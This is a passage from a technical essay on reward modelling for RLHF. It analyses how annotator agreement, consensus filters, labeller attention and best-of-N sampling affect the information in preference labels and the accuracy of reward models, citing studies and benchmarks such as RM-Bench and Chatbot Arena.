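| InstructGPT, held-out labellers | 77.3% | 0.114 | 45% |
| Researchers, human summary against model summary | 80% | 0.100 | 40% |
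| TaP, human annotators | about 80% | 0.100 | 40% |

By this measure, none of these datasets is badly saturated on average. If every InstructGPT pair had the same margin, that margin would be about 1.6. But an average can come from a very uneven mixture. If half the pairs in a dataset had a margin of 0.5 and half had a margin of 4, the agreement rate would be 75%, and the pairs with the smaller margin would provide 93% of the information.

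The implied information is also too high if people disagree for reasons other than a close margin. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators favoured different responses in 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2, the predecessor of the dataset that Wang and colleagues built. That figure excludes pairs where every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference, so at least one annotator had a clear preference in each pair counted. Many of these disagreements therefore probably reflect different tastes or a missed error.

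The formula also fails when labellers can choose a tie. MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts on a five-point scale. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. For that rate, the formula would give slightly more information than a toss-up carries, which is impossible.

Many papers report Cohen's κ instead of raw agreement. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With two options and each response equally likely to appear first, κ is 2A − 1 and the information per label is (1 − κ)/4. A κ of 1 then means the labels carry no information about the margins. The correction instead addresses the problem that annotators may give the same answer almost every time. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators who checked 200 pairs of test items agreed 99.5% of the time,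 yet κ was 0. This happens when one annotator always gives the same answer and the other departs from it once.

Agreement also limits how accurate a reward model can be. Even a model that always ranks the better response higher will be wrong whenever a labeller chooses the worse one. For an agreement rate A, the best possible accuracy lies between A and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2, depending on how the margins vary. For InstructGPT's training labellers, this range is 72.6% to 83.6%. InstructGPT's reward models predicted these labellers' choices 72.4% of the time and those of labellers outside the training set 69.6% of the time, so a large part of their error could be unavoidable.

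### Agreement and accuracy by strength of preference

If agreement rises with the margin, people should agree more when they report strong preferences. Designers in *DesignPref* (2025) each compared 600 pairs of user interfaces and graded how strongly they preferred one. They used the strongest grades for only 24% of judgements. Across 20 types of screen, agreement tended to be higher where strong judgements were more common (correlation 0.77). In *ResponseRank* (2025), Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues use agreement as a proxy for preference strength, though they warn that such proxies are often noisy and confounded.

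Asking the same person twice rules out differences in taste between people as a cause of disagreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 10 participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time overall, but only in 17 of the 29 cases (59%) where they had first called it "slightly better". That is close to what guessing would produce, although 29 cases are too few for a precise estimate. The paper concluded that the slight preferences were too inconsistent and tested its models only on pairs with a "much better" response.

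Meta collected much more data for its Llama 2 chat models, with over 1.4 million comparisons in 14 batches (*Llama 2*, 2023). Annotators wrote a prompt, received responses from two model variants, and graded their preference on a four-point scale. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness model, accuracy on helpfulness data | Safety model, accuracy on safety data |
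|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The paper also reports that annotators agreed more on distinct pairs, but gives no figures. Without them, we can't tell how much of the low accuracy on slight preferences comes from the reward model and how much from unpredictable labels. Even a perfect model would predict only 62% of labels correctly at a margin of 0.5.

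Meta's researchers argued that accuracy on distinct responses matters most for improving the chat model. That is reasonable while the model still produces many bad answers, because avoiding them brings the largest gain. But as the models improved, the share of "negligibly better" pairs rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" pairs fell. The reward model therefore had to compare more of the pairs on which it was least accurate.

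### What a consensus filter does

Developers often discard the pairs that annotators disagree on. Wang and colleagues asked three to five annotators to grade each pair from −3 to 3, with no zero. They kept the three grades closest together and discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points. The filtered dataset had a weighted κ of 0.890, which they attribute partly to the filtering.

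Keeping only the most similar votes raises agreement even if the votes are random. If five people choose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three will always pick the same response. A developer who keeps three matching votes for each pair of responses will see perfect agreement on all of them.

A dataset's κ can also be high because annotators use strong grades. Weighted κ compares the squared gap between two annotators' grades for the same pair with the squared gap expected if their grades were unrelated. Wang and colleagues report a κ of 0.896 for general prompts and 0.857 for multilingual ones. The annotators of general prompts also gave more extreme, more spread-out grades, perhaps because, as the paper suggests, their labelling company had trained them to. A rough calculation from the published spreads gives an average squared gap of about 0.9 in both subsets, so the annotators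 of general prompts don't seem to have agreed more closely.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether the released strength grades predict agreement. They held out one annotator's vote at a time and kept only cases where the remaining annotators all favoured the same response. The held-out vote matched theirs in 96.35% of cases where their average strength grade was at most 1.5, and in every case where it was higher. The researchers caution that these rates apply only when the remaining annotators agree.

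The perfect agreement rate follows from Wang and colleagues' filter, which excludes pairs whose three remaining grades span more than two points. If two of those grades favour the same response and average more than 1.5, a third grade favouring the other response would put the pair over that limit. The audit therefore provides little evidence about how often annotators would agree on unfiltered pairs.

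#### A pool of close and wide pairs

Suppose half the pairs in a pool have a margin of 0.5 and half have a margin of 4. Three labellers judge each pair, and the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, with one consensus label for each. A pair survives with probability

p³ + (1 − p)³ = 1 − 3p(1 − p).

| | Margin 0.5 | Margin 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool before filtering | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that all three labellers agree | 29.5% | 94.7% |
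| Share of the pool after filtering | 24% | 76% |
| Log-odds that the consensus label favours the better response | 1.5 | 12 |
| Information in three separate labels | 0.705 | 0.053 |
| Average information left after filtering, per original pair | 0.396 | 0.00005 |

The filter removes most of the close pairs. It also triples the apparent log-odds of every pair it keeps, because the odds of a unanimous vote for the better response are p³ to (1 − p)³, which is e^(3Δ) to 1. A reward model trained on these labels will learn margins three times too large. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, this triples every weight and leaves the tradeoffs unchanged. But when the developer trains a language model against these rewards, the same penalty for moving away from the starting model will be a third as strong relative to the reward.

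The filter keeps about half the original information, nearly all of it in the close pairs. The wide pairs make up 76% of the filtered dataset but contribute almost no information, because the filter removes the occasional disagreements that showed how wide their margins were.

A majority vote would keep every pair but distort the margins unevenly. The log-odds of the majority label are 0.75 for the close pairs and 6.9 for the wide ones, so the wide margins become about nine times as large as the close ones instead of eight.

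The filter helps because careless labels rarely pass it. If labellers answer 5% of pairs at random, a single label at a margin of 4 favours the worse response 4.2% of the time, and random answers account for more than half of those cases. A unanimous label favours the worse response less than 0.01% of the time. At a margin of 0.5, requiring unanimity lowers the rate from 38% to 19%, but most of the votes it removes come from attentive labellers.

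#### What happened when researchers filtered labels

The best experimental evidence is old, and it goes against filtering. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers rated their confidence on a nine-point scale. For each labeller, the researchers estimated the confidence level above which labels would match the researchers' own 80% of the time. Labels below that level improved the reward model less than labels above it, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping labellers with poor agreement rates did not help either.

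Taking the most common of three labels improved reliability, raising agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This is close to the Bradley–Terry model's prediction of about 78% if everyone shares the same preferences and every pair has the same margin. The team still usually collected only one label per pair so that it could label as many pairs as possible.

Some evidence also supports Wang and colleagues' approach. Their reward models did better on two benchmarks than models trained on several older datasets, but the datasets differed in their prompts, responses and annotators as well as their filtering. The low repeat rate for slight preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is a good reason to distrust a single slight label, but a weaker reason to discard slight labels from training, where errors in different directions can average out.

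A strict filter can also remove much of a dataset. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators compared pairs of images and could choose either image or a tie. They were unanimous on 42.4% of pairs, so requiring full agreement would discard more than half of the data. Excluding ties usually removes less, but the share varies between datasets. According to Khorasani and colleagues, it removes about 6% of the training pairs in HelpSteer3 and 22% in HelpSteer2.

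### How training uses obvious pairs

Each labelled pair pulls the weights in the direction of its feature difference. If z is the winner's features minus the loser's, and p̂ is the probability that the current model gives to the observed label, the update is proportional to

(1 − p̂) z.

At the start of training, when all the weights are zero, p̂ is 0.5 for every pair. Once the model has learned a margin of 4 for a pair, the expected label scales the gradient by only 0.018, and at a margin of 6 by only 0.0025. Further training on these pairs will hardly change the model.

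A label that contradicts the model's prediction on an obvious pair still produces a gradient close to the maximum size. If a pair's true margin is 4 and the model has learned it exactly, 98.2% of the labels each push the predicted margin up with a gradient of size 0.018, and the other 1.8% each push it down with a gradient of size 0.982. The two groups cancel out, so the few dissenting labels contribute half of the total gradient magnitude.

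Early in training, obvious pairs have the most influence. In the sleep example, the full answer differs from the broken one by (4, 1) on detail and caution (the broken pair), and from the short, cautious one by (2, −1) (the serious pair). When all the weights are zero, the average log-likelihood gradient is (1.95, 0.49) for labels on the broken pair and (0.20, −0.10) for labels on the serious pair. If the dataset contains equal numbers of each, the weight on detail initially grows more than five times as fast as the weight on caution, even though caution has the larger true weight. Labels on the serious pair correct this only after the model has largely fitted the broken pair.

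Developers may stop training before the correction is complete, because training for too long can cause overfitting. Meta trained the Llama 2 reward models for only one pass over the data after finding that longer training led to overfitting. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted even within one pass when OpenAI shuffled all the comparisons together, because each response appeared in several of them. OpenAI solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt at once.

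#### When every label fits

If some set of weights predicts every label correctly, the labels are separable and the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite, so the scale of the reward keeps growing during training. A consensus filter makes separability more likely by removing dissenting labels. Even without a filter, large networks can often fit every label, including the mistakes.

The direction of the weights can still converge, and that direction determines the tradeoffs. When the learned margins are large, each pair's pull on the weights is close to e^(−w·z), so the pairs with the smallest margins dominate. If two pairs have learned margins of 5 and 7, the first pulls about 7 times as strongly for the same feature difference. After the weights double, the margins are 10 and 14, and the first pair pulls about 55 times as strongly. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for a linear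 model trained by gradient descent, the direction converges to the one that maximizes the smallest margin for weights of a given length. The convergence is very slow, and the theorem does not directly cover a network whose features also change during training.

This can produce the wrong tradeoff. Suppose a developer has one label on each sleep pair, and both favour the full answer. The direction that maximises the smallest margin is (2, −1), so the model will eventually treat caution as a fault. The broken pair doesn't affect this result because its margin is larger. Labellers actually value caution, and they prefer the full answer on the serious pair only 60% of the time. A single label on that pair doesn't record the 40% who disagree, and neither do several labels that all agree.

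### Shortcuts and misleading test scores

Many rules can explain an obvious preference. The full sleep answer is longer than the broken one, more detailed, more cautious and better formatted, and it ends with a complete sentence. A reward model that preferred any one of these properties would choose correctly. With two attributes, half of all weight directions rank the broken pair correctly, including some that penalise caution.

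Testing on similar pairs doesn't reveal which rule the model has learned. Suppose one reward model uses the true weights and another simply prefers more detail. On new pairs like the full and broken answers, both match the labellers 98.8% of the time. Now suppose a tenth of the test pairs involve a tradeoff: one answer is three points lower on detail but three points higher on caution, and labellers choose it 77% of the time. The accurate model scores 97% overall and the detail-only model scores 91%. The detail-only model prefers the wrong response in every tradeoff pair, but a developer might still consider 91% a good result.

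Meta's safety data shows how much a reward model's measured accuracy depends on the mix of test pairs. In 18% of pairs, the preferred response was safe and the other was unsafe, and the final safety reward model ranked 94.3% of these pairs correctly. Its accuracy was 56.9% when both responses were safe (47% of pairs) and 59.9% when both were unsafe. If the test set had contained only safe-against-unsafe pairs, the same model would have appeared to need little improvement.

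Labels on close pairs are noisy, so researchers have good reason to test on clear preferences. The summarisation team used only high-confidence labels to choose between reward models. Reporting accuracy separately for each grade, as Meta did, shows how accurate a reward model is on close pairs. Developers can also collect several labels on each close test pair and check whether the model's predicted probabilities match how the votes split.

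#### Benchmarks with misleading style

RewardBench was a popular test of reward models, but Wang and colleagues consider it obsolete. The best models exceed 95% accuracy, and some of the questions contain accidental clues. In its maths questions, for example, the correct and incorrect solutions present the final answer in different formats, so a reward model could score well by recognising the format.

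RM-Bench is harder to pass this way. It pairs good responses from a strong model, GPT-4o, with copies that have errors inserted, sometimes by changing a single word. People checked that the original was correct and the copy was wrong. Each response has a concise version, a longer version, and a longer version with headings, bold text and lists. A question is "easy" if the correct response has the more elaborate style and "hard" if the incorrect one does.

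Wang and colleagues tested reward models on it in 2025. All the models in this table except the Nemotron model in the last row started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model.

| Training data or model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, general, science and code | 92.1% | 85.7% | 71.1% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 86.5% | 85.4% | 80.0% |
| HelpSteer3, code only | 94.0% | 82.1% | 52.2% |
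| HelpSteer2-Preference | 91.0% | 82.1% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 92.2% | 76.8% | 48.0% |

The model trained only on code scores highest on easy questions but is barely better than chance on hard ones. Its annotators were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, which may explain why it favours elaborate responses. A developer who relied on the easy questions would choose it over the multilingual model, which scores lowest on easy questions and highest on hard ones.

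Much of the difference comes from length, which Lambert also lists as a known source of bias in RLHF. When both responses are concise, the model trained on general, science and code data picks the correct one 84.6% of the time, but this falls to 59.8% when the incorrect response is longer. The multilingual model's accuracy falls only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

The multilingual annotators gave more slight preferences, and a model trained on their roughly 8,000 pairs did nine points better on hard questions than one trained on four times as many. The larger share of close comparisons can't fully explain this gain. Grades in HelpSteer2-Preference were also concentrated near zero, yet the model trained on them scored only 64.5% on those questions. The multilingual pairs also came from different prompts and a different labelling company.

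RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects errors and gives them more weight than style. A one-word error may be hard to spot, but a careful reader who spots it might strongly prefer the correct response. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether the model balances detail against caution as labellers do.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the reward model that scored better on hard questions didn't produce the better language model. They trained the same chat model against each reward model and tested it on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts. Its score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the general, science and code reward model, but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one. The general, science and code reward model also did better on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 Turbo judges the responses, and on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can identify correct answers. Some of this advantage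 may come from longer responses if judges such as GPT-4 Turbo also favour them, but the JudgeBench result suggests that the reward model had learned more than a preference for length.

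## When harder pairs are worth less than easier ones

Suppose labellers compare two answers to a question about sleep, one full and one short and cautious, and the full one recommends a supplement that reacts badly with a common medicine. A labeller who knew this would strongly prefer the short answer, but most labellers skim past it and the vote comes out near 50–50. These labels carry very little information because the labellers missed the difference that matters, but the Bradley–Terry formula treats the pair as close and its labels as almost maximally informative. An easier pair can also be worth more when the developer has few labels and only wants to rank responses.

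### Close differences and hidden differences

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* replaces σ(Δ) with

P(first beats second) = σ(η + βΔ).

Here Δ is the margin the labeller would have after considering everything relevant, and β is the attention factor introduced earlier. The new term η is a default, a pull towards one response that has nothing to do with its quality. This pull could come from the response's position on the screen or a familiar format.

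The formula comes from the theory of rational inattention, in which people gain from choosing the better option but spend effort κ on each unit of information they gather. If they balance the two optimally, the log-odds of their choice equal a default plus β times the difference in value, where β = 1/κ. A difference that takes more effort to see therefore affects the vote less. The derivation holds only for a given state of the evidence, but the paper uses the formula as a reasonable approximation for labels in general.

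Suppose the true margin in the supplement example is 4 and β is 0.1. The log-odds are then 0.4, the same as for a close pair that labellers judge with full attention.

| | Close pair | Hidden difference | Obvious pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.4 | 4 | 6 |
| Attention factor β | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Vote for the better response | 60% | 60% | 99.8% |
| Information per label, β²p(1−p) | 0.240 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 |
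| Lowest standard error of the margin, 100 labels | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |

When the difference between two responses is hidden from annotators, their votes look like votes on a close pair, but the labels are no more informative than labels on a pair where one response is broken.

Attention to harder pairs has to fall a long way before they are worth less than easier ones. A toss-up gives as much information about its margin as a fully attended pair at a margin of 2 when β for the toss-up drops to 0.65. The equivalent β is 0.27 for a margin of 4 and 0.10 for a margin of 6. Mild inattention on close pairs is therefore at most a reason to avoid exact ties, and a poor reason to switch to lopsided comparisons.

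Inattention also makes it harder to find out which response is better. To tell a margin of δ from one of −δ with an error rate of at most α, the developer needs at least

4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

labels, so halving attention quadruples the minimum. At a 5% error rate, the pair with the hidden supplement problem needs at least 21 labels. If labellers gave it their full attention, a single label would be right 98% of the time.

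A developer who knew β could correct for it, but the labels determine only the product βΔ. If β and Δ are both unknown, their joint information matrix is singular, so more votes of the same kind cannot distinguish a small difference from a large one that labellers miss. The developer needs other evidence, which they could get, for example, by telling half the labellers about the supplement and seeing whether the share who prefer the cautious answer rises from 60% towards 98%.

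### Inconsistent votes in Chatbot Arena

Inattention does more damage when it varies between pairs. The paper gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose labellers easily notice what is wrong with C when they see it beside B, but not when they see it beside A. A then beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, while B beats C with 88%. With 100 votes on each pair, A collects 120 wins and B collects 128. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons ranks responses by total wins, so it puts B first even though the majority is correct on every pair.

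No set of scores can reproduce these votes. If A's margin over B is 0.4 and B's over C is 2, A's margin over C should be 2.4, but the vote implies 0.4. In general, scores can fit the log-odds exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. Votes from annotators who are equally attentive on every pair pass this test, because equal attention only rescales the rewards. Votes that consistently favour a style also pass, so the test cannot detect whether a reward model has learned a bias towards, say, concise answers.

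The paper applied the test to 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. After dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, 15,001 votes remained, covering 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of model scores could explain it. Random sampling alone would produce 2.5% on average and exceed 3.5% only one time in twenty. In 2,000 simulated datasets, a share at least as high as the observed one was rare (p = 0.008).

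The departure is small. After a rough correction for noise, the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits per comparison, about the same as missing a typical win rate by two percentage points. The departure also weakens when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

These votes are poor evidence for the attention model in particular, because they combine many prompts and many people, and mixing either can create cycles even when every voter pays full attention. The study compares whole language models, so it cannot show whether labellers paid less attention to the harder pairs of responses. It does show that a single score per model is slightly wrong for this dataset.

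### Whether close or complex choices lower attention

Even careful labellers often choose the slightly worse of two close responses, so a high error rate on close pairs is a sign of carelessness only if it exceeds what the margin predicts. For example, the Bradley–Terry model predicts the 59% repeat rate for slight preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* if the margin is 0.9 and labellers are fully attentive. There are too few cases, however, to rule out some inattention.

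The experiment with rotated bars is larger, with 31,854 judgements, and the experimenters knew the true differences. A logistic curve with a slope of 1.14 described the pooled choices. If people had stopped trying on close pairs, the curve should have been flatter around the middle. Instead, they took longer over near-ties. Individual slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, so near a tie, a label from the most sensitive participant carried 36 times as much information about the difference as one from the least sensitive.

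Bars differ in one visible respect, while two long answers may differ in ten. The large, cancelling differences that best reveal a tradeoff may therefore lower attention. With attention included, the information a label gives about the weights is

β²p(1 − p)zzᵀ.

Doubling every difference in a balanced pair quadruples zzᵀ, but if this also halves the labeller's attention, the pair is no more informative than before. A developer should therefore enlarge the differences only while attention falls by a smaller factor than the differences grow.

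The developer can check this with the series of sleep answers, where the vote crossed 50% at the point where two extra points of caution offset three of detail. If β is 0.5 throughout, the 77% vote becomes 65% and the 23% vote becomes 35%, but the crossing does not move, so the estimated tradeoff is still 1.5. If β is close to zero, the vote stays near 50% along the whole series, which shows that labellers are missing the differences.

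This protection fails if labellers notice one attribute more than another. Suppose they register all of the detail but only half of the caution. The vote then crosses 50% at four extra points of caution instead of two, and the estimated tradeoff falls from 1.5 to 0.75. The crossing also shifts if labellers favour the longer answer regardless of quality. A bias of 0.5 log-odds units lowers the estimate from 1.5 to 1.24, however many labels the developer collects.

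In the bar experiment, each extra second spent looking at one option was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it. People may look longer at what they are already inclined to choose, so this does not prove that looking caused the choice. But a default of that size would reverse the majority on any pair whose attended margin was smaller than 0.91 and in the opposite direction. It would not change the winner of a wide pair, so wide pairs are safer for ranking, although the default distorts their margins too.

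### Labellers with different tastes

Low agreement can also come from labellers who are attentive and consistent but have different preferences. Suppose half of them favour the first response by a margin of 4 and the other half favour the second by the same margin. Two labellers chosen at random agree half the time, so the formula I = (1 − A)/2 gives the maximum information. Yet a labeller asked twice would give the same answer 96.5% of the time. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the labels would give a margin of 0, even though no labeller has a margin near 0.

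A label on this pair instead reveals which group the labeller belongs to. It carries 93% as much information about the groups' relative sizes as a direct and truthful answer would. This helps a developer decide whose preferences to follow, but it gives little information about how strongly either group holds its view.

Smoother variation among labellers limits what a developer can learn about the average labeller. Suppose labellers' weights vary around an average with a standard deviation of 0.5 along the direction in which two responses differ. The average labeller is equally likely to choose either response, and each labeller judges the pair once. The table gives the approximate information per label about the average weight.

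| Size of the difference | Identical labellers | Labellers with varying weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 16 | 2.2 |

Doubling the difference always quadruples the information if labellers are identical. When their weights vary, doubling it from 4 to 8 adds only about 40%, because most labellers then firmly favour one option or the other, and the vote mainly measures how many favour each. Very large tradeoffs are therefore less useful than the simple model suggests. A developer can avoid some of this loss by having each labeller judge several pairs and estimating each labeller's weights, as *The End Justifies the Mean* does for choices between patients.

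### Why wide margins help with ranking

The other main argument for easier pairs is about ranking, which depends only on the order of the learned rewards. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) build their analysis on this fact in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* A learned margin has the right sign if its error is smaller than the true margin, so an error of 1 can reverse a margin of 0.4 but not a margin of 4.

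For any threshold k, they show that

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − C / (k²λ),

where C shrinks as the number of labels grows and λ is the connectivity of the training comparisons. The second term limits how many test pairs can have an error as large as k. For example, if the root-mean-square error is 0.5, at most 6% of pairs can have an error of 2 or more.

Connectivity measures how well the training pairs can distinguish reward models that disagree on the test responses. Any two candidate reward models have a ratio, which is their average squared disagreement about the training margins divided by the variance of their disagreement across the test responses. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio over all pairs of models. It is low when two models can nearly agree on every training pair and still rank the test responses differently. For a linear reward,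 it is the smallest eigenvalue of S/n after rescaling the features by their spread in the test data, so it measures coverage.

Luo and colleagues also quantify how much less a reward error costs when the best response is clearly ahead. They assume that close contests for first place are rare, with a parameter α between 0 and 1 that rises as such contests become rarer. The loss from trusting the learned reward is then at most of order

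(squared error in the rewards)^(1/(3 − 2α)).

Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.01 limits the loss to 0.22 when α is 0, and this limit falls towards 0.01 as α approaches 1. The paper describes the assumption as a property of high-quality preference data, but its lemma translates the assumption into gaps between the true rewards. Discarding the labels people disagree on does not create those gaps.

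#### Experiments with artificial rewards

Pukdee and colleagues tested their theory on small artificial problems with 16 possible responses. In one experiment, they kept the order of the responses but spaced the scores evenly, which widened the smallest margins. Models trained on the evenly spaced scores ranked responses more accurately, especially when they had few training pairs. The gain was largest on the pairs whose original scores were closest.

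This is good evidence that wide margins make ranking easier, but the experiment widened them by changing the reward. A developer cannot make people care more about the difference between two good answers, and replacing that pair with a more lopsided one does not widen the original margin.

Another experiment kept the reward fixed and varied where the rejected responses came from. The paper calls low-scoring ones "easy negatives" and high-scoring ones "hard negatives". Both extremes lowered connectivity, and low connectivity was associated with poor accuracy, although high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

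The names are slightly misleading. The design samples rejected responses with probability proportional to e^(αr), where r is a response's score and α now sets the difficulty. To keep the target reward fixed, it must sample chosen responses with probability proportional to e^((α+1)r). These two distributions are almost the same at α = −16, where both responses come from the bottom of the range, and at α = 16, where both come from the top. The experiment shows that comparing only the best responses with each other gives poor coverage, but it doesn't show how obvious comparisons perform.

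### Best-of-N pairs

A common way to produce more lopsided pairs is to sample N responses to a prompt, pick the best, and pair it with either a random one of the others or the worst. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, studied how N affects what a reward model learns.

They start with a simpler version in which the rejected response is a separate random sample. Let F be the share of sampled responses that are no better than a given response. The given response is the best of N if one of the N draws produces it and the other N − 1 are no better, so its chance of being chosen is roughly N × F^(N−1) times its chance of appearing in a single draw. The reward that fits the pairs is the logarithm of this ratio, and the margin between responses with shares F and F′ is

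(N − 1) log(F / F′).

This form assumes that no single response is common. The paper's general version adds a term that stays bounded as N grows.

| Ranks of the two responses among samples | Margin, N = 2 | Margin, N = 8 | Margin, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th and 90th percentiles | 0.10 | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| 90th and 50th percentiles | 0.59 | 4.1 | 8.8 |
| 50th and 10th percentiles | 1.6 | 11 | 24 |

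These margins depend only on N and how the responses rank, not on how strongly labellers prefer one to another, so changing N changes the target reward. The responses keep their order, but the developer can no longer use the learned reward to predict how a vote would split. Raising N from 2 to 16 also increases the margin between two very good responses from near zero to a useful 1.4, while pushing the mediocre and bad ones far into the tail.

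#### Results on real prompts

For the main experiment, Pukdee and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and generated responses with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used an existing reward model to pick the best response and to set the correct answers on the test set. They then trained a linear layer on top of a frozen copy of the Llama model.

With few pairs, a larger N gave higher accuracy. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 worked as well as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. With more pairs the advantage disappeared, but a small N never gave higher accuracy than a large one.

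This fourfold reduction in training pairs is consistent with saturation. The labels contained no errors, because the reward model that picked the winners also defined what was correct. So, as with labellers who never make mistakes, a pair's usefulness depends on whether plausible reward models disagree about the winner, not on p(1 − p). The trained layer had 4,096 inputs, twice the number of pairs in the smaller dataset, so many reward models fitted every label and still disagreed about fairly obvious new pairs.

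A rough calculation gives a similar reduction. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 16 responses beats a random one of the other 15 by 1.9 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.1 when N is 2. Early in training, the weights follow the average feature difference, and irrelevant differences average out equally fast in both cases. The wider gap would then reduce the number of pairs needed by a factor of about 2.8.

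The saving in labelling is less clear. The paper recommends a large N when labels are scarce, and says that a tournament can find the best of N responses with about log₂N comparisons. But log₂N is the number of rounds, and finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons. At that rate, 2,048 best-of-16 pairs would require 30,720 human comparisons, nearly four times as many as 8,192 ordinary pairs. A developer who paid for them could also train on all 15 results for each prompt rather than one pair. The recommendation makes sense when people can pick out the best option at a glance, which the paper suggests is possible for images. It also makes sense when an automatic judge picks the best response, though labels are seldom scarce then.

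Generation costs point the same way. The best-of-16 dataset required 32,768 responses, twice as many as the N = 2 dataset.

#### Why a small N won in the artificial data

On the artificial data, by contrast, a large N was better when there were few training pairs, but from 8,192 pairs onwards N = 2 matched or beat every larger N. At 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percent.

Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to connectivity. As N grows, the chosen response is nearly always one of the best few, so the comparisons come to resemble a star, with the best response at the centre and no comparisons between mediocre responses.

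Saturation probably explains much of the loss too. The problem had 16 prompts with 16 possible responses each, and at the largest dataset size every prompt had about 8,192 pairs. With N = 2, the five worst responses to a prompt are chosen about 800 times in total, and the better ones among them are chosen more often, which reveals their order. With N = 8, the five are chosen less than once in total on average. Each still appears about 500 times as the rejected response, but the outcome of those comparisons is practically certain.

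The connectivity measure doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how predictable the outcomes are. When every response has its own score, Pukdee and colleagues' formula gives a connectivity of 2.13 if all pairs of 16 responses appear equally often, and 1.07 if the best response is compared equally often with each of the other 15. Connectivity only halves, although the labels in the second case may provide almost no information about the order of the bad responses. The neural network in the experiment shares parameters between responses, so its connectivity may differ from these figures.

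### The sigmoid's slope inside the bounds

Both papers give accuracy bounds in terms of margin and connectivity, with no obvious penalty for saturation. The penalty is in a constant. In the appendices, the proofs divide the estimation error by

σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)),

where every reward lies between −B and B. Since 2B is the largest possible margin, this is the slope of the sigmoid at the most lopsided pair, the same quantity that Zhu and colleagues call γ. It multiplies the error term by about 10 when B is 1 and by about 400 when B is 3.

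Treating the multiplier as a constant is reasonable when the reward is fixed, but much less so for best-of-N data. The bound assumes that the candidate rewards include the target, and the target's margins grow with N. With 16 equally common responses, the margin between the best and the worst is 3.4 when N is 2 and 21 when N is 8. The multiplier therefore rises from at least 33 to at least 1.7 billion, while the larger N explicitly improves the bound by only a factor of 16. With the multiplier included, the bound gets worse as N grows. Accuracy need not get worse, since this is a worst-case bound, but the bound does not justify recommending a large N.

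Chen and Mazumdar's result about the direction of the weights better explains why wider margins can help. When every margin widens in proportion, some pairs remain close, and votes on those pairs become more decisive. If every margin tripled, two answers 0.4 apart would become 1.2 apart, and the minimum number of labels needed to pick the better one with a 5% risk of error would fall from 21 to 3. A larger β has the same effect, which is why clearer instructions or more careful labellers help with ranking. A developer who instead replaces close pairs with lopsided ones gets wider margins but loses the close votes that carry most of the information about direction.

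### The conflict that remains

The UltraFeedback result still conflicts with a policy of always seeking close pairs. A reward model with thousands of parameters and a few thousand labels first has to learn what good answers look like, and it seems to learn this faster from lopsided pairs. Close pairs should become more valuable once the model ranks obvious pairs correctly. It is unclear where that switch should happen, and it did not happen within the range of sizes in that experiment.

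The right mixture also depends on which comparisons the reward model will have to make. In further tests with 512 pairs and N = 4, Pukdee and colleagues changed how often the sampled responses came from different parts of the quality range. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy and adding high-scoring ones clearly reduced it. The reward model was tested on separating harmful responses from acceptable ones, so comparisons between two excellent responses were of little use. On school maths problems, removing medium-scoring responses helped, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to the model's answers already being strong. This is plausible, but a developer would have found the result hard to predict.

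Wide margins may also help when training the language model. Pukdee and colleagues cite recent findings that a language model learns more effectively from a reward with more variance. If the reward barely distinguishes the model's own responses, the model has little to learn from, even if the reward ranks them correctly. These findings concern the variance of the learned reward, which depends on the labellers' preferences as well as on the choice of pairs.

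The experiments with real prompts report average accuracy over all test pairs, which can hide errors on tradeoffs, as it did for the detail-only model. To settle the question, researchers would need to fix the number of human judgements, include in it every comparison used to find the best of N, and report accuracy separately on pairs whose strengths and weaknesses nearly cancel.

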